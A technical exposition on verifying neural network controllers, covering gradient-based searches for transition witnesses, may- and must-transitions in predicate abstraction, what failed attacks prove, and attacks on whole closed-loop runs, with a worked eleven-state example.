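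The same attack works on a controller when the question is about small errors around one state. In that case, Marzari and colleagues point out, checking that the controller never chooses an unsafe action can amount to checking its robustness. A transition condition has no original input, so the attack searches within the source group instead of a ball around one input, and the distance it moves does not matter.

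Let f_b(s) be the network's score for action b in state s. The margin of action a is

m_a(s) = f_a(s) − max over b ≠ a of f_b(s),

and the attack tries to

maximise m_a(s) subject to s ∈ P, g(s) and u(s) ∈ Q,

where P is the source group, Q is the target group, g is the condition under which a is applicable, and u(s) is the successor of s. The search does not have to reach the maximum. It can stop at any state where the margin is positive and the constraints hold.

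The gradient of the margin is the gradient of f_a minus the gradient of the strongest rival's score. Computing it takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back. The strongest rival can change from one step to the next, and the search may then zigzag, gaining on one rival while losing ground to another. A common remedy replaces the maximum with a smooth function of all the rival scores,

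(1/τ) · ln Σ exp(τ · f_b(s)),

with the sum running over the rivals b ≠ a. This value is never below the true maximum, so a positive smoothed margin implies a positive real one. With k rivals, it exceeds the maximum by at most ln(k)/τ. The driving game Racetrack has nine actions and therefore eight rivals, so at τ = 10 the error is at most about 0.21.

State variables, unlike pixels, often have different ranges. The Racetrack map is 35 squares long and 12 wide, and the state also includes two velocities. A step of one unit is small for the first position variable but may be large for a velocity. It makes sense to divide each variable by its range before the search, or to give each its own step size.

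### Constraints on the state and its successor

In Vinzent and colleagues' setting, the three constraints on s are usually easy to handle because they are linear. The 2021 version allows only inequalities as predicates. Since the variables are integers, negating a predicate gives another inequality. For example, if x ≤ 4 is false, then x ≥ 5. Every group is therefore the set of states that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. According to Vinzent and Hoffmann, the applicability conditions are also lists of linear constraints, and actions change the variables by linear formulas.

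This last property lets the attack express the condition on the successor as a condition on the state before the action. If u(s) = Ms + c for some matrix M and vector c, then the requirement w · u(s) ≤ d is the same as

(Mᵀw) · s ≤ d − w · c.

All the constraints now concern s alone, and together they define a region R with flat sides.

The example with two integer variables x and y, each from 0 to 5, shows how much this can narrow the search. An action lowers x by 1, and the search is for states where it leads from the group x ≥ y to the group x < y. The successor condition x − 1 < y means x ≤ y for integers, which combined with the source condition x ≥ y leaves only x = y. Since x − 1 may not be negative, R is the diagonal from (1, 1) to (5, 5). The point (4, 2) is in the source group but not in R, and its projection is (3, 3). From there the search can move only along the diagonal, because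 the projection removes the part of each step perpendicular to it.

When the constraints only limit the range of each variable, projection means setting any value that is too high or too low to the nearest permitted one. For a single violated constraint w · s ≤ d, the nearest point is

s − ((w · s − d) / ‖w‖²) · w.

With several slanted constraints, the program can solve a small optimisation problem or repeatedly project onto each violated constraint in turn. Repeated projection approaches a point in R, but not always the nearest one.

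Projection becomes difficult when the constraints are not linear. The attack can then subtract a penalty from the objective and maximise

m_a(s) − λ · Σᵢ max(0, hᵢ(s)),

where each constraint has the form hᵢ(s) ≤ 0 and λ is a positive weight. The choice of λ matters. In the eleven-state system, suppose that the search for a move right from B to U enforces the range of B, from 5 to 8, by projection and the condition x ≥ 7 by a penalty. At x = 5, the margin falls by 1 for each unit of x, while the penalty term rises by λ. With λ = 0.5, the margin dominates and the search stays at 5. With λ = 2 and a step size of 1, it moves to 6 and then to the upper end of the range, 8, which is a witness.

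A condition such as "x ≤ 2 or x ≥ 7" splits the region into separate pieces, and a gradient search that starts in one may never reach the other. The simplest solution is to search each piece separately. This also works for systems in which a run ends when it reaches a goal. A source state must then violate at least one of the conditions that define the goal, so the attack runs one search for each of these conditions.

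### The search and the final check

In the complete procedure, η is the step size and R is the region of real-valued states that satisfy the source, applicability and successor constraints.

```
find_witness(P, a, Q):
    repeat for each restart:
        s ← a random point in R
        repeat for each step:
            c ← s with every integer variable rounded
            if c lies in P
               and a is applicable in c
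               and the controller chooses a in c
               and the successor of c under a lies in Q:
                return c
            s ← projection onto R of  s + η · (gradient of m_a at s)
    return "nothing found"
```

If R is empty, no witness exists for any network, and the procedure is unnecessary. When the procedure uses penalties, R contains only the constraints that the program enforces by projection, and the last line of the loop combines the penalty term with the margin.

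Every reported transition is true because the "if" condition checks all four parts of the transition condition, using the real controller and the real transition rule. Any state c that passes is therefore a witness, however the search found it. A poor step size, a badly chosen λ or a mistake in the gradient code can make the search miss witnesses, but cannot produce a false transition. A mistake in the check itself could, but the check is simple. It runs the network once, tests some inequalities and applies the action.

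Vinzent and colleagues use a check of this kind elsewhere in their 2023 method. When a solver produces a concrete unsafe run without considering the network, the program evaluates the controller on each state to see whether it would choose the run's actions.

Like the solver's answers, the result is only as accurate as the model of the actions. Rounding matters less than for sound bounds if the check runs the network with the same software and hardware as the real controller. Otherwise, a witness with a margin very close to zero might not hold on the deployed system. The program can avoid this by requiring a slightly larger margin, but it will then miss some witnesses.

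### Gradient steps in the eleven-state system

In the eleven-state system, the margin of "right" is m(x) = |x − 5.5| − 0.8, so its gradient is +1 above 5.5 and −1 below it. The table shows the search with a step size of 1.

| Question | Region R | Start | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the controller ever go right in B? | 5 to 8 | 6 | to 7 | witness 7, margin 0.7 |
| Does the controller ever go right in B? | 5 to 8 | 5 | to 4, then back to 5 | nothing found |
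| Does it go right from B to U? | 7 to 8 | 7 | none | witness 7, margin 0.7 |
| Does it go right from B to U? | 7 to 8 | 8 | none | witness 8, margin 1.7 |
| Does it go right from B to B? | 5 to 6 | 6 | to 7, then back to 6 | nothing found |

The first question has no target, so the check omits the condition on the successor. Starting from 6, the search finds a witness in one step. Starting from 5, the gradient points out of the group, so the projection returns the search to the boundary, and this repeats at every later step. To reach the nearby witnesses 7 and 8, the search would first have to cross 5.5, where the margin is lowest.

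Requiring the successor to lie in U makes the problem easier, because it shrinks the region to the range from 7 to 8. Both integers in that range are witnesses, so every start succeeds without using the gradient. An extra condition does not always help, because it may also remove most of the witnesses or split the region into pieces.

In the last row, the search fails because no witness exists. The output is the same as in the second row, where one does.

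Restarts reduce the risk of getting stuck. A search that starts at a random point between 5 and 8 fails if that point is below 5.5, which happens with probability 1/6. Three independent starts all fail with probability 1/216. If a single start succeeds with probability p, k independent starts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. But p is unknown and may be tiny in a system with many variables. With p = 0.001, even a thousand starts all fail about 37% of the time.

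The search can also stall because the gradient is 0. This happens at exactly x = 5.5, where both neurons have input 0 and common software sets the derivative of a ReLU to 0. A random start is unlikely to hit that one point, but in larger networks all the neurons that matter to the margin may be off throughout a region, and the search then stalls anywhere in it. Only another start, or a search that does not use the gradient, can get out of such a region.

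### Rounding to integer states

The gradient search treats integer variables as real numbers, so the states it visits may not exist. The procedure therefore rounds each point before checking it, which can lose a solution in two ways.

In the first case, no integer solution exists. Suppose the attack looks for a state where "left" beats "right" by more than 0.5, which means that m(x) is below −0.5. This holds everywhere between 5.2 and 5.8, including at 5.5, where m is −0.8. But it holds at no integer, because the lowest value of m at an integer is −0.3, at 5 and 6. A search over the real numbers finds 5.5 and rounds it to 5 or 6, and the check correctly rejects the rounded state.

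In the second case, an integer solution exists but rounding goes to the wrong neighbour. For example, the search for "right" in B from x = 6, this time with a step size of 0.1, reaches 6.4 after four steps. The margin there is 0.1, but 6.4 rounds to 6, where the margin is −0.3. A program that rounded and checked only at the first positive margin would miss the witness at 7. To avoid this, the procedure above rounds and checks at every step, not only at the end. One step after 6.5, it checks 7 and succeeds.

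Rounding can also break a constraint. If R requires x + y = 5, the point (2.5, 2.5) satisfies it, but rounding both values up gives a sum of 6 and rounding both down gives 4. The program could test every way of rounding the fractional variables up or down. Ten such variables give 1,024 combinations, which is feasible for a small network, but the number doubles with each added variable and soon becomes too large. Alternatively, the program can round one variable, keep it fixed, and continue the search over the others. This resembles the branch and bound method for exact tests, but it follows only one branch, so failing to find a transition doesn't prove that none exists.

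None of this arises when the variables are real numbers, and the attack can then pass its points directly to the check. This is the case for the Turtlebot robotics benchmark that Jain, Cascioli and colleagues use in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*.

### Controllers restricted to applicable actions

Many controllers use an applicability filter, which removes the inapplicable actions before the controller chooses the one with the highest score. The filter changes what the controller does, so the attack needs a different margin. The maximum now covers only the rivals that are applicable in s:

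m_a(s) = f_a(s) − max over applicable b ≠ a of f_b(s).

If action a is applicable and has no applicable rivals, the controller chooses it. An unfiltered run stops in states 9 and 10 of the eleven-state system, but the filtered controller goes left there, so state 9 becomes a witness for a move from U to B. An attack on the original margin of "left", which is −2.7 at state 9 and −3.7 at state 10, would find nothing.

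For a solver, the filter is expensive. For each rival, it has to consider two possibilities: either the chosen action has a higher score, or the rival is inapplicable. A rival may have several rules, each with its own list of conditions, and it is inapplicable only if at least one condition fails in every rule. With three rules of four conditions each, there are already 4³ = 64 ways for this to happen. Vinzent and Hoffmann measured the cost on a Blocksworld problem with four blocks and 16 neurons per layer. Verification took 5 seconds without the filter and 8,550 seconds with it. A better encoding of the constraints brought this down to 17 seconds. (The runs with the filter also took account of goal states, which added little.)

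An attack avoids most of this work because the program can test which actions are applicable at any given state. However, the margin jumps when the search crosses a boundary where a strong rival becomes inapplicable, and the gradient before the boundary doesn't reflect this jump. The search may therefore keep trying to beat a rival that it could have avoided. One solution is to run extra searches that leave the rival out of the margin, each requiring a different one of its applicability conditions to fail.

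The filter can also change whether a controller is safe. In the same experiments, one controller for the 8-puzzle was safe without the filter and unsafe with it. An unfiltered controller can be safe merely because it gets stuck, so an attack on the unfiltered network may miss transitions that the deployed system makes.

### Actions with several outcomes

When an action has several possible outcomes, the network's choice is the same for all of them, but the successor differs. The attack can therefore use the same margin for every outcome and change only the successor formula.

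One witness can establish several transitions. If the controller chooses an action in some state, every possible outcome of that action there is a real transition to the group it lands in. This also applies to states that the search visits on its way to a different target. The search from x = 5 failed to find a state where the controller goes right, but at x = 5 the controller goes left to 4, so the program could record a real transition from B to A.

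In the probabilistic version of 2026, Vinzent and colleagues define a transition by the group that each outcome leads to, together with the probabilities, so a witness must be a single state that satisfies the conditions for all the outcomes. Suppose that "right" sometimes slips in the eleven-state system and moves x by 1 instead of 2. From 7, a normal move leads to 9 in U and a slip leads to 8 in B. From 8, both lead to U. States 7 and 8 are therefore witnesses for different probabilistic transitions. For the one in which both outcomes lead to U, the attack must find a state with x + 2 ≥ 9 and x + 1 ≥ 9, which leaves only 8.

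Other systems have infinitely many outcomes. Jain and colleagues allow an action to set a variable to any value in an interval, and control engineers describe disturbances in a similar way. The attack can search for this unknown value together with the state. The value does not affect the controller's choice in that step, so it enters only through the successor condition. A witness then consists of a state and a particular value, and it shows that the transition can happen but not how likely it is.

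### Searching without a gradient

Some controllers have no useful gradient. Jain and colleagues study tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree compares one variable at a time with a threshold until it reaches a number. The ensemble's scores are therefore constant within boxes and jump at their edges, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Jain and colleagues analyse these controllers with a program called Veritas, which maximises the same margin as the attack above. Veritas starts with a box around all the permitted states and narrows it until only one end point of each tree remains possible. The scores are then constant throughout the box. If the margin is positive, the controller chooses the action everywhere in the box, so the search yields a box of candidates instead of a single candidate. Veritas is an exact test because, unlike an attack, it can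 also establish that no such box exists.

Veritas accepts only limits on individual variables, so Jain and colleagues express other linear constraints as penalties. For each assignment of integer values that violates a constraint, they add a tree that lowers the action's score. The reduction equals the gap between upper and lower bounds on all possible scores, so the action cannot score higher than the other actions there. If all scores lie between −4 and 6, the penalty is 10. This enforces the constraint exactly, with no weight to tune, but the number of trees makes it practical only for constraints on a few variables. The penalty would also work poorly in a gradient search, because it is the same size however badly a state violates the constraint and so gives no direction for reducing the violation.

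A simpler method works for any controller that the program can run, even if its internal structure is unknown. Starting from an integer state in the region, it changes each variable by 1 in both directions, evaluates the margin at each neighbour that satisfies the constraints, and moves to the best one, so it needs no rounding. This takes two evaluations per variable, or eight per step in Racetrack, which has four variables. In the eleven-state system, the margin is −0.3 at both 5 and 6, so a search that accepts equally good neighbours can go from 5 to 6 and then to 7, whereas the gradient search got stuck. On the diagonal x = y, the simpler search could not move, because changing one variable alone leaves the region, so it would need moves that change both.

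With many variables, it may help to try the most influential ones first. Vinzent, Wu and colleagues rank variables by a measure of sensitivity that could serve this purpose. For a variable v in state s, it is

sens(v) = Σ_b | f_b(s with v at its maximum) − f_b(s with v at its minimum) |.

The measure requires only two evaluations of the network per variable, but it does not account for the network's outputs between the two extremes. In the eleven-state system, the score of "right" is 4.7 at x = 0 and 3.7 at x = 10, while the score of "left" is always 0. The sensitivity of x is therefore only 1, although the score of "right" drops below zero between these two states and the controller's choice changes twice.

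A gradient from a different network may also be useful. Jain and colleagues trained their tree ensembles to imitate neural controllers, so an attack on a tree ensemble could follow the gradient of the original neural network and run the final check on the ensemble. If the two often agree, many candidates should pass, and the check rejects those on which they disagree.

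## What do transitions found by attack prove about safety?

When an attack finds a witness, it proves that the controller makes one move between two abstract states, from at least one concrete state. Safety depends on whole runs, which are sequences of many moves. A path of confirmed moves from a starting abstract state to an unsafe one does not prove that the controller is unsafe, and failing to find such a path does not prove that it is safe.

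### Three nested relations

A transition between abstract states consists of a source group, an action and a target group. For a given system and controller, let

- Found be the set of transitions for which an attack has returned a witness;
- Real be the set of transitions that exist, because at least one state satisfies the transition condition;
- Allowed be the set of transitions that a relaxed test accepts.

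Then Found ⊆ Real ⊆ Allowed.

Every transition in Found is also in Real, because the attack returns a state only after checking that it satisfies all four parts of the transition condition, which makes it a witness for that transition.

Every transition in Real is also in Allowed, because it has a witness s and the relaxed test accepts any transition with a witness. If the test drops some parts of the condition, s still satisfies the rest. If the test lets integer variables take any real value, s is still one of the permitted points. If the test rejects transitions whose margin has an upper bound of zero or less, it can't reject one with witness s, because the bound is at least as high as the margin at s, which is positive.

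In the eleven-state system, nine transitions satisfy the parts of the condition that do not involve the network. The table compares an interval test with a weak attack that checks only the highest state in each range. The controller goes right when m is positive and left when it is negative.

| Move | Possible source states | Interval bound on m | Interval test | Witnesses | Weak attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
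| right, A to A | 0 to 2 | 2.7 to 4.7 | accepts | 0, 1, 2 | finds 2 |
| right, A to B | 3, 4 | 0.7 to 1.7 | accepts | 3, 4 | finds 4 |
| right, B to B | 5, 6 | −0.8 to 0.2 | accepts | none | finds nothing |
| right, B to U | 7, 8 | 0.7 to 1.7 | accepts | 7, 8 | finds 8 |
| left, A to A | 1 to 4 | 0.7 to 3.7 | rejects | none | finds nothing |
| left, B to A | 5 | −0.3 | accepts | 5 | finds 5 |
| left, B to B | 6 to 8 | −0.3 to 1.7 | accepts | 6 | finds nothing |
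| left, U to B | 9 | 2.7 | rejects | none | finds nothing |
| left, U to U | 10 | 3.7 | rejects | none | finds nothing |

Found has four transitions, Real has five and Allowed has six. The attack misses the move left from B to B because it checks 8, where the controller goes right. The interval test accepts the move right from B to B, which does not exist.

Because of this nesting, any path through Found is also a path through Real and through Allowed. Real also has a path for every run of the concrete system, so if the abstraction is safe, the controller is safe. But Found can lack some of these paths, and it can also contain paths that no run follows.

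### Witnesses that do not join

Suppose an attack returns state 4 as a witness for the move from A to B and state 7 as a witness for the move from B to U. Both witnesses are correct, because the controller goes from 4 to 6 and from 7 to 9. Found now contains a path from A through B to U, and every state in A is a start state. Yet the reachable states are 0 to 6, so no run enters U.

The first move ends in group B and the second begins there, but at a different state. Every move from A into B ends at 5 or 6, and every move from B into U begins at 7 or 8, so choosing other witnesses would not connect them. Bride, Julliand and Masson (2015) point out in *Tri-Modal Under-Approximation for Test Generation* that the concrete instances of the steps in a path of such transitions may be disconnected, so the concrete system may have no corresponding path.

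A better attack does not solve this problem. If it found every witness, Found would equal Real, the exact abstraction, which still over-approximates the system's runs. Found under-approximates the transitions, but not the runs or the reachable groups.

Vinzent and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such a path can be spurious. In the first, the movement rules alone exclude the path. They exclude the path from A through B to U because two moves right add 4 to x and no state in A is above 4, so no controller could reach 9 that way. In the second, the movement rules permit the path, but the controller chooses a different move at some point. For example, suppose A and B are merged into one group, C = {0, …, 8}. The controller goes right from C to C in states 0 to 4, and right from C to U in states 7 and 8. Three moves right from state 3 would give 3, 5, 7, 9, which follows the path C, C,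 C, U. But the controller goes left at 5. The abstraction contains the second step only because the controller goes right in other states of C.

Whole runs can also fail to join when outcomes are random. Vinzent and colleagues note that several abstract paths to an unsafe state may each match a real run, but from different start states. Suppose that one start state leads to an accident with probability 3% along one path, and another in the same group does so with probability 3% along a different path. Adding the paths gives 6%, although no single start state has a risk above 3%, so the controller is safe if the user accepts up to 5%. Their program therefore looks for one start state from which all the paths in a chosen set are real. If it finds one, the combined probability is real too, but the program may overlook a different set of paths that would also exceed the limit.

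### One missed transition

The opposite error is more dangerous. Change one constant in the example's network, so that

m(x) = ReLU(x − 5.5) + ReLU(5.5 − x) − 0.4.

The margin at 5 and 6 is now 0.1, and the controller goes right wherever it can. Every run ends in an unsafe state. For instance, the system goes from 3 to 5, then 7, then 9, and from 4 to 6, then 8, then 10.

Suppose the attack has confirmed the moves from A to A, A to B and B to B. It then searches for a move from B to U with the penalty method, starting at 5 with λ = 0.5. As in the original system, the margin outweighs the penalty and the search stays at 5. The controller goes right at 5, but this leads to 7, which is not in U, so the attack finds no move from B to U.

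With one transition missing, Found has no path to U, although all five start states actually lead there. A relaxed test could not make this mistake, because it accepts every real transition. To prove safety, a verifier must therefore keep each transition until a sound test rejects it, no matter how many attacks have failed to confirm it.

### May-transitions and must-transitions

Confirmed transitions fail to join because a witness describes only one state of the source group. Software verification researchers call a transition with at least one witness a *may-transition*, so Real is exactly the set of may-transitions. In a forward *must-transition*, every source state has a successor in the target, so these transitions do join.

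Must-transitions can be chained. Start with any state in the first group. It has a successor in the second group, and whichever state that is, it has a successor in the third, and so on. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2013), in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification*, express this as an inclusion between sets of action sequences:

behaviours of the must-abstraction ⊆ behaviours of the system ⊆ behaviours of the may-abstraction.

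One might have expected Found to satisfy this inclusion. With both kinds of transition, a verifier can prove some properties and disprove others. According to Godefroid, in *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking*, over-approximations alone can prove only properties of all behaviours, such as safety.

The requirement is demanding enough that none of the five real transitions in the eleven-state system is a forward must-transition. With smaller groups of states, some transitions do meet it. The controller takes every state in {1, 2} into {3, 4}, and every state in {3, 4} into {5, 6}, so a run that starts in {1, 2} is in {5, 6} after two steps.

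### Chains that give a real run

Backward must-transitions, in which every target state has a predecessor in the source, are used to find errors. Ball and colleagues argue that one concrete state leading to an error is enough to show it.

Ball (2004), in *A Theory of Predicate-Complete Test Coverage and Generation*, supplies the rule for combining the two kinds. A path corresponds to a real run if it consists of

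1. any number of backward must-transitions, then
2. at most one ordinary may-transition, then
3. any number of forward must-transitions.

The proof starts with the may-transition in the middle, which takes a witness s to its successor t. The backward must-transitions guarantee that s has a predecessor in the group before it, which has a predecessor in the group before that, and so on back to the first group. The forward must-transitions guarantee that t has a successor in the next group, and so on to the last. Each step starts in the state where the previous one ends, so together they form one run.

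The example shows that the order of the transitions matters. The move right from B to U is a backward must-transition, since 9 and 10 are the only unsafe states and the controller reaches them from 7 and 8. The move from A to B is only a may-transition, and it comes first, which is the wrong order. Nothing guarantees that a run from A can reach 7 or 8. If the move from A to B were also a backward must-transition, every state in B would have a predecessor in A, and U would be reachable.

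Even a valid chain proves only that a run leads from some state in the first group to some state in the last. Bride and colleagues warn that the run's first state may not be a start state, because a group can contain both start states and others. They therefore compute the states that the system can reach within a few steps and accept only chains that begin among them. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. The run's last state may also be safe, since Vinzent and colleagues count a group as unsafe if even one of its states is. A chain proves a controller unsafe if the first group contains only start states and the last only unsafe states. If all the transitions are forward must-transitions, the first group needs only one start state, and if all are backward must-transitions, the last group needs only one unsafe state.

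### Real runs that these chains miss

Ball's rule never accepts a false path, but it can miss a real one. In an example from Ball and colleagues, a program adds 3 to x if x is below 6, then subtracts 3 if x is above 7. The values are grouped as low (x < 6), high (x > 7) and middle (everything in between). From x = 5 the program goes to 8 and back to 5, so a real run leads from the low group to the high one and back. But both steps are only may-transitions. The step up is one because 0 becomes 3, which is still low, and no low value leads to 100. The step down is one because 10 becomes 7, which is in the middle group, and no high value leads to 0.

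They solve this by attaching a condition to each transition. The condition for the step up describes the states where the program can land, and the condition for the step down describes the states from which it reaches the low group. Both conditions are x < 9, which only the value 8 satisfies within the high group. The two sets therefore overlap, and the steps can be joined. For the path from A through B to U, the corresponding sets are {5, 6} and {7, 8}, which do not overlap.

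With a neural network, computing these sets exactly can require working through the ReLU cases again. An alternative is to follow concrete states from step to step and use the groups only to record which groups have been visited. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-Approximation Refinement* (Păsăreanu, Pelánek and Visser, 2007) does this for programs and shows that it can cover more real behaviour than must-transitions.

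### Proving that every state makes a move

An attack cannot prove a must-transition, because each result concerns only the state it checked. It can confirm that the controller goes right at states 3 and 4, and if the group contains only those two states, checking both proves the transition by enumeration. Enumeration is impossible when a group contains billions of states. An attack can refute a must-transition by finding a source state that the controller sends elsewhere. State 0, for example, shows that the controller does not always move from A to B.

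A sound bound covers the whole group at once. For the move right from {3, 4} to {5, 6}, let x range from 3 to 4:

- x − 5.5 lies in [−2.5, −1.5], so ReLU(x − 5.5) is 0;
- 5.5 − x lies in [1.5, 2.5], so ReLU(5.5 − x) also lies in [1.5, 2.5];
- m(x), which is their sum minus 0.8, lies in [0.7, 1.7].

The lower bound of 0.7 is positive, so the controller chooses "right" in every state of the group. The remaining conditions do not involve the network. "Right" is applicable up to 8, and adding 2 takes 3 to 5 and 4 to 6. The must-transition therefore exists.

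Relaxed tests use the upper bound of the range to prove that the controller never chooses an action. If the range includes both positive and negative values, neither bound shows whether the controller ever chooses that action.

Bounds can also prove backward must-transitions. Since "right" always adds 2, the only possible predecessors of 9 and 10 under this action are 7 and 8. Both lie in B, and m is at least 0.7 between them, so the controller reaches every state in U from some state in B. If target states have several possible predecessors, the verifier has to show that the controller moves to each target from at least one of its predecessors, which is harder.

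Attacks and bounds therefore establish different kinds of facts about a group. Ball and colleagues distinguish these with six truth values: true in all states, false in all states, true in at least one, false in at least one, mixed, and unknown. In B, the witness 7 shows that the statement "the controller goes right" is "true in at least one". State 5, where the controller goes left, then changes the statement's value to "mixed". No attack can establish "true in all states" for a group too large to enumerate.

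Splitting groups usually makes an abstraction more precise, but it can destroy a must-transition. *Input-based Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement* (Onderka and Ratschan, 2024) describes this as a known problem of early methods, in which a verifier could lose the ability to prove something it had already proved. In the eleven-state system, the controller takes 4 to 6, 6 to 5 and 5 to 4, so {4, 5, 6} has a must-transition to itself, and a run that enters this group never leaves. If we split this group into {4} and {5, 6}, then {5, 6} has no must-transition to either group, because the controller takes 5 to 4 but 6 to 5.

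One remedy is a transition with several targets, which guarantees only that each source state has a successor in one of them. The group {5, 6} has such a transition to {4} and {5, 6} together. But a path that picks one target at each step may still be spurious, as Onderka and Ratschan show with a different example. In the eleven-state system, a path that stays in {5, 6} for three states in a row is spurious, because 6 leads to 5 and 5 leads to 4.

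### Are many failed attacks evidence of safety?

A failed attack does not prove that a transition is impossible. Engineers routinely trust systems that have survived a lot of testing, and thousands of failed attacks may similarly make it probable that the transition does not exist. But that conclusion depends on assumptions that the attacks themselves do not justify.

The main assumption is that whenever a witness exists, each independent search finds one with probability at least p. If p is 0.001, the chance that every search misses an existing witness falls below 5% after 2,995 searches. Someone who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a witness exists could then lower that to about 5%. But if p is 0.00001, the same number of failures lowers it only to about 49%, and we can't tell from the number of failures which value of p applies.

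Drawing states at random from a finite group guarantees a value of p. If the group has N states and at least one is a witness, each draw finds a witness with probability at least 1/N. For a large group, guaranteeing that the chance of missing every witness is below 5% then takes about 3N draws, whereas checking every state once takes N checks and gives a proof. Random draws save work only if witnesses, where they exist, make up more than a tiny share of the group. A gradient search may do much better than random draws, but how much better depends on the shape of the network's scores, which the verifier doesn't know.

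One could instead estimate p by running the attack on transitions that a solver has already confirmed. This is informative if the undecided transitions resemble the confirmed ones, but they may not, because transitions still undecided after many attacks are likely to be the ones with few or isolated witnesses. Training can also make the estimate unreliable, because an attack that the controller has learned to resist is likely to fail even if other witnesses remain.

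A high success rate for single transitions also does not imply a high probability of safety. Suppose a verifier treats 500 failed attacks as proof that the transitions they targeted are impossible, and each conclusion has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. The probability that all 500 are right is about 0.7%. Not every missed transition would lead to an unsafe state, but in the modified example a single one did.

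Failed attacks can contribute to a proof if there is a known limit on how fast the margin can change. In the original eleven-state system, each neuron's output changes by at most 1 per unit of x, so the margin m changes by at most 2 per unit. If the margin at some point is −d, it cannot be positive within a distance of d/2. Evaluating m at 5, 5.5 and 6 gives −0.3, −0.8 and −0.3, which rules out witnesses up to 5.15, from 5.1 to 5.9, and from 5.85 upward. These ranges cover the whole interval from 5 to 6, so the controller never goes right there. The three failed checks prove this only when combined with the slope limit, which is itself a sound bound.

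Statistical tests of whole runs instead bound the probability of an accident. If 3,000 independent runs contain no accident, then with 95% confidence the accident rate under the same conditions is below about 1 in 1,000 runs. This may be good enough for some uses, but it does not show that the unsafe states are unreachable, and it gives little evidence about other conditions. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) argues that justifying deployment also requires an argument about what happens after the assessment ends. An adversary with continuing access could leave the system alone throughout the tests and interfere later. Until the adversary interferes, no statistical test could distinguish the system from one that nobody has attacked.

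In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) search for states that violate a robustness condition and use them to improve the controller during training. They do not treat the end of this search as a guarantee. After training, they verify the controller with alpha-beta-CROWN. The regions they certified were up to 78 times as large as the region certified by a method based on linear matrix inequalities, which they derived for comparison.

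### The verdict for each outcome

The table lists what each result proves, assuming the model of the system is correct. A single witness proves the controller unsafe only if it is a start state with an unsafe successor, because the two states then form a complete run.

| Outcome | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An attack finds a transition | At least one state in the source makes the move | Whether any run reaches such a state |
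| A search finds a concrete run from a start state to an unsafe state | The controller is unsafe | How many other runs are unsafe |
| An attack fails | Nothing | Whether the transition exists |
| A relaxed test accepts a transition | Nothing | Whether the transition exists |
| A sound test refutes a transition | No state in the source makes the move | Whether another path leads to an unsafe state |
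| Sound refutations remove every path from a start group to an unsafe group | The controller is safe | Nothing about this safety property |
| A sound bound establishes a forward must-transition | Every state in the source makes the move | Whether any run reaches the source |

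## What changes when the attack targets a whole run of the system?

An attack can also look for a complete unsafe run. It chooses the state where the run starts, or the errors that occur along the way, and simulates the controller and the system step by step. Each step starts from the state that the previous step reached, whereas witnesses found for separate transitions may not connect into a run. If the run begins in a permitted start state and enters an unsafe state, the controller is unsafe under the model that the attack used. This search is harder because a choice at the start may matter only many steps later.

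### Following the gradient through the loop

Let sₜ be the state after t steps, π the controller and f the rule that produces the next state. If the sensors are off by eₜ and an outside disturbance adds dₜ, then

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ + eₜ)) + dₜ.

The controller responds to the reading sₜ + eₜ, but the system moves from its real state sₜ.

The attack needs a number that measures how close a state is to an accident. Let h(s) be positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones. To make the state after n steps unsafe, the attack lowers h(sₙ) by following its gradient, which the chain rule gives in two passes. The program first simulates the run and stores its states. It then works backward from the last step:

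pₙ = ∇h(sₙ) and pₜ = Aₜᵀ pₜ₊₁, where Aₜ = ∂f/∂s + (∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s).

The matrix Aₜ describes how a small change in the state at step t alters the next state. Its first term is the direct effect. The second is the effect through the controller, which receives a different reading and so outputs a different action a. One backward pass yields the gradient for everything the attack might choose:

- for the start state, p₀;
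- for the disturbance dₜ, pₜ₊₁;
- for the observation error eₜ, ((∂f/∂a)(∂π/∂s))ᵀ pₜ₊₁.

The attack takes a step against the gradient, projects the result back into the permitted range and simulates again. A run that is safe at step n still violates safety if it was unsafe at an earlier step, so in practice the attack lowers the smallest value of h along the run.

Sometimes a program can simulate the system but not differentiate it, for instance because the controller works from camera images. It can then estimate the gradient by changing each start variable slightly and rerunning the simulation, which takes one more simulation than there are variables. Havens, Keivan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Revisiting PGD Attacks for Stability Analysis of Large-Scale Nonlinear Systems* for a controller that balances a pendulum using two colour images. The images contain 42,336 numbers, but the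 pendulum's state has only two variables, so each gradient needed only three simulations.

### Why long runs are hard to search

The gradient for the start state contains the product of all the matrices from A₀ to Aₙ₋₁. With one state variable, these are ordinary numbers. If each is 0.9, their product after 100 steps is about 0.00003, and the gradient gives the attack almost no information about which way to move. If each is 1.1, the product is about 13,800, so a tiny change in the start state greatly changes the final state, and the gradient is a useful guide only over a tiny distance.

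A good controller tends to produce vanishing gradients because it brings nearby states together. Havens and colleagues therefore advise against simulating too many steps, but a run with too few may end before the failure appears.

Controllers with a finite list of actions add another problem, because the action stays the same under most small changes in the state and jumps at the boundaries. The derivative ∂π/∂s is therefore zero almost everywhere. Suppose x in the eleven-state system can take any real value. A run from 4.2 goes right to 6.2 and then left to 5.2, while a run from 4.4 goes right to 6.4 and right again to 8.4. The state after two steps jumps by 3 when the start passes 4.3, but its gradient with respect to the start is 1 on both sides and does not reflect the jump. The gradient with respect to observation errors is zero.

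One remedy is to fix the sequence of actions in advance and require each action to have a positive margin at its step, since margins have useful gradients. If each action changes the state linearly, every later state is a linear function of the start state, and the search resembles a one-step attack with n copies of the network. However, the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, and the nine actions of Racetrack allow about 3.5 billion ten-step sequences.

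The number of variables can also grow with the length of the run. A search for a start state always has as many variables as the state, but a search for errors needs new variables at every step, so four sensors and 2,500 steps give 10,000 variables. Havens and colleagues say this growth is a likely obstacle to extending their method to disturbances.

### Three threat models

What an unsafe run proves depends on what the attack was free to choose.

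| Threat model | What the attack chooses | What an unsafe run proves |
|---|---|---|
| Start state | One permitted start state | The controller fails even with perfect sensors and undisturbed dynamics |
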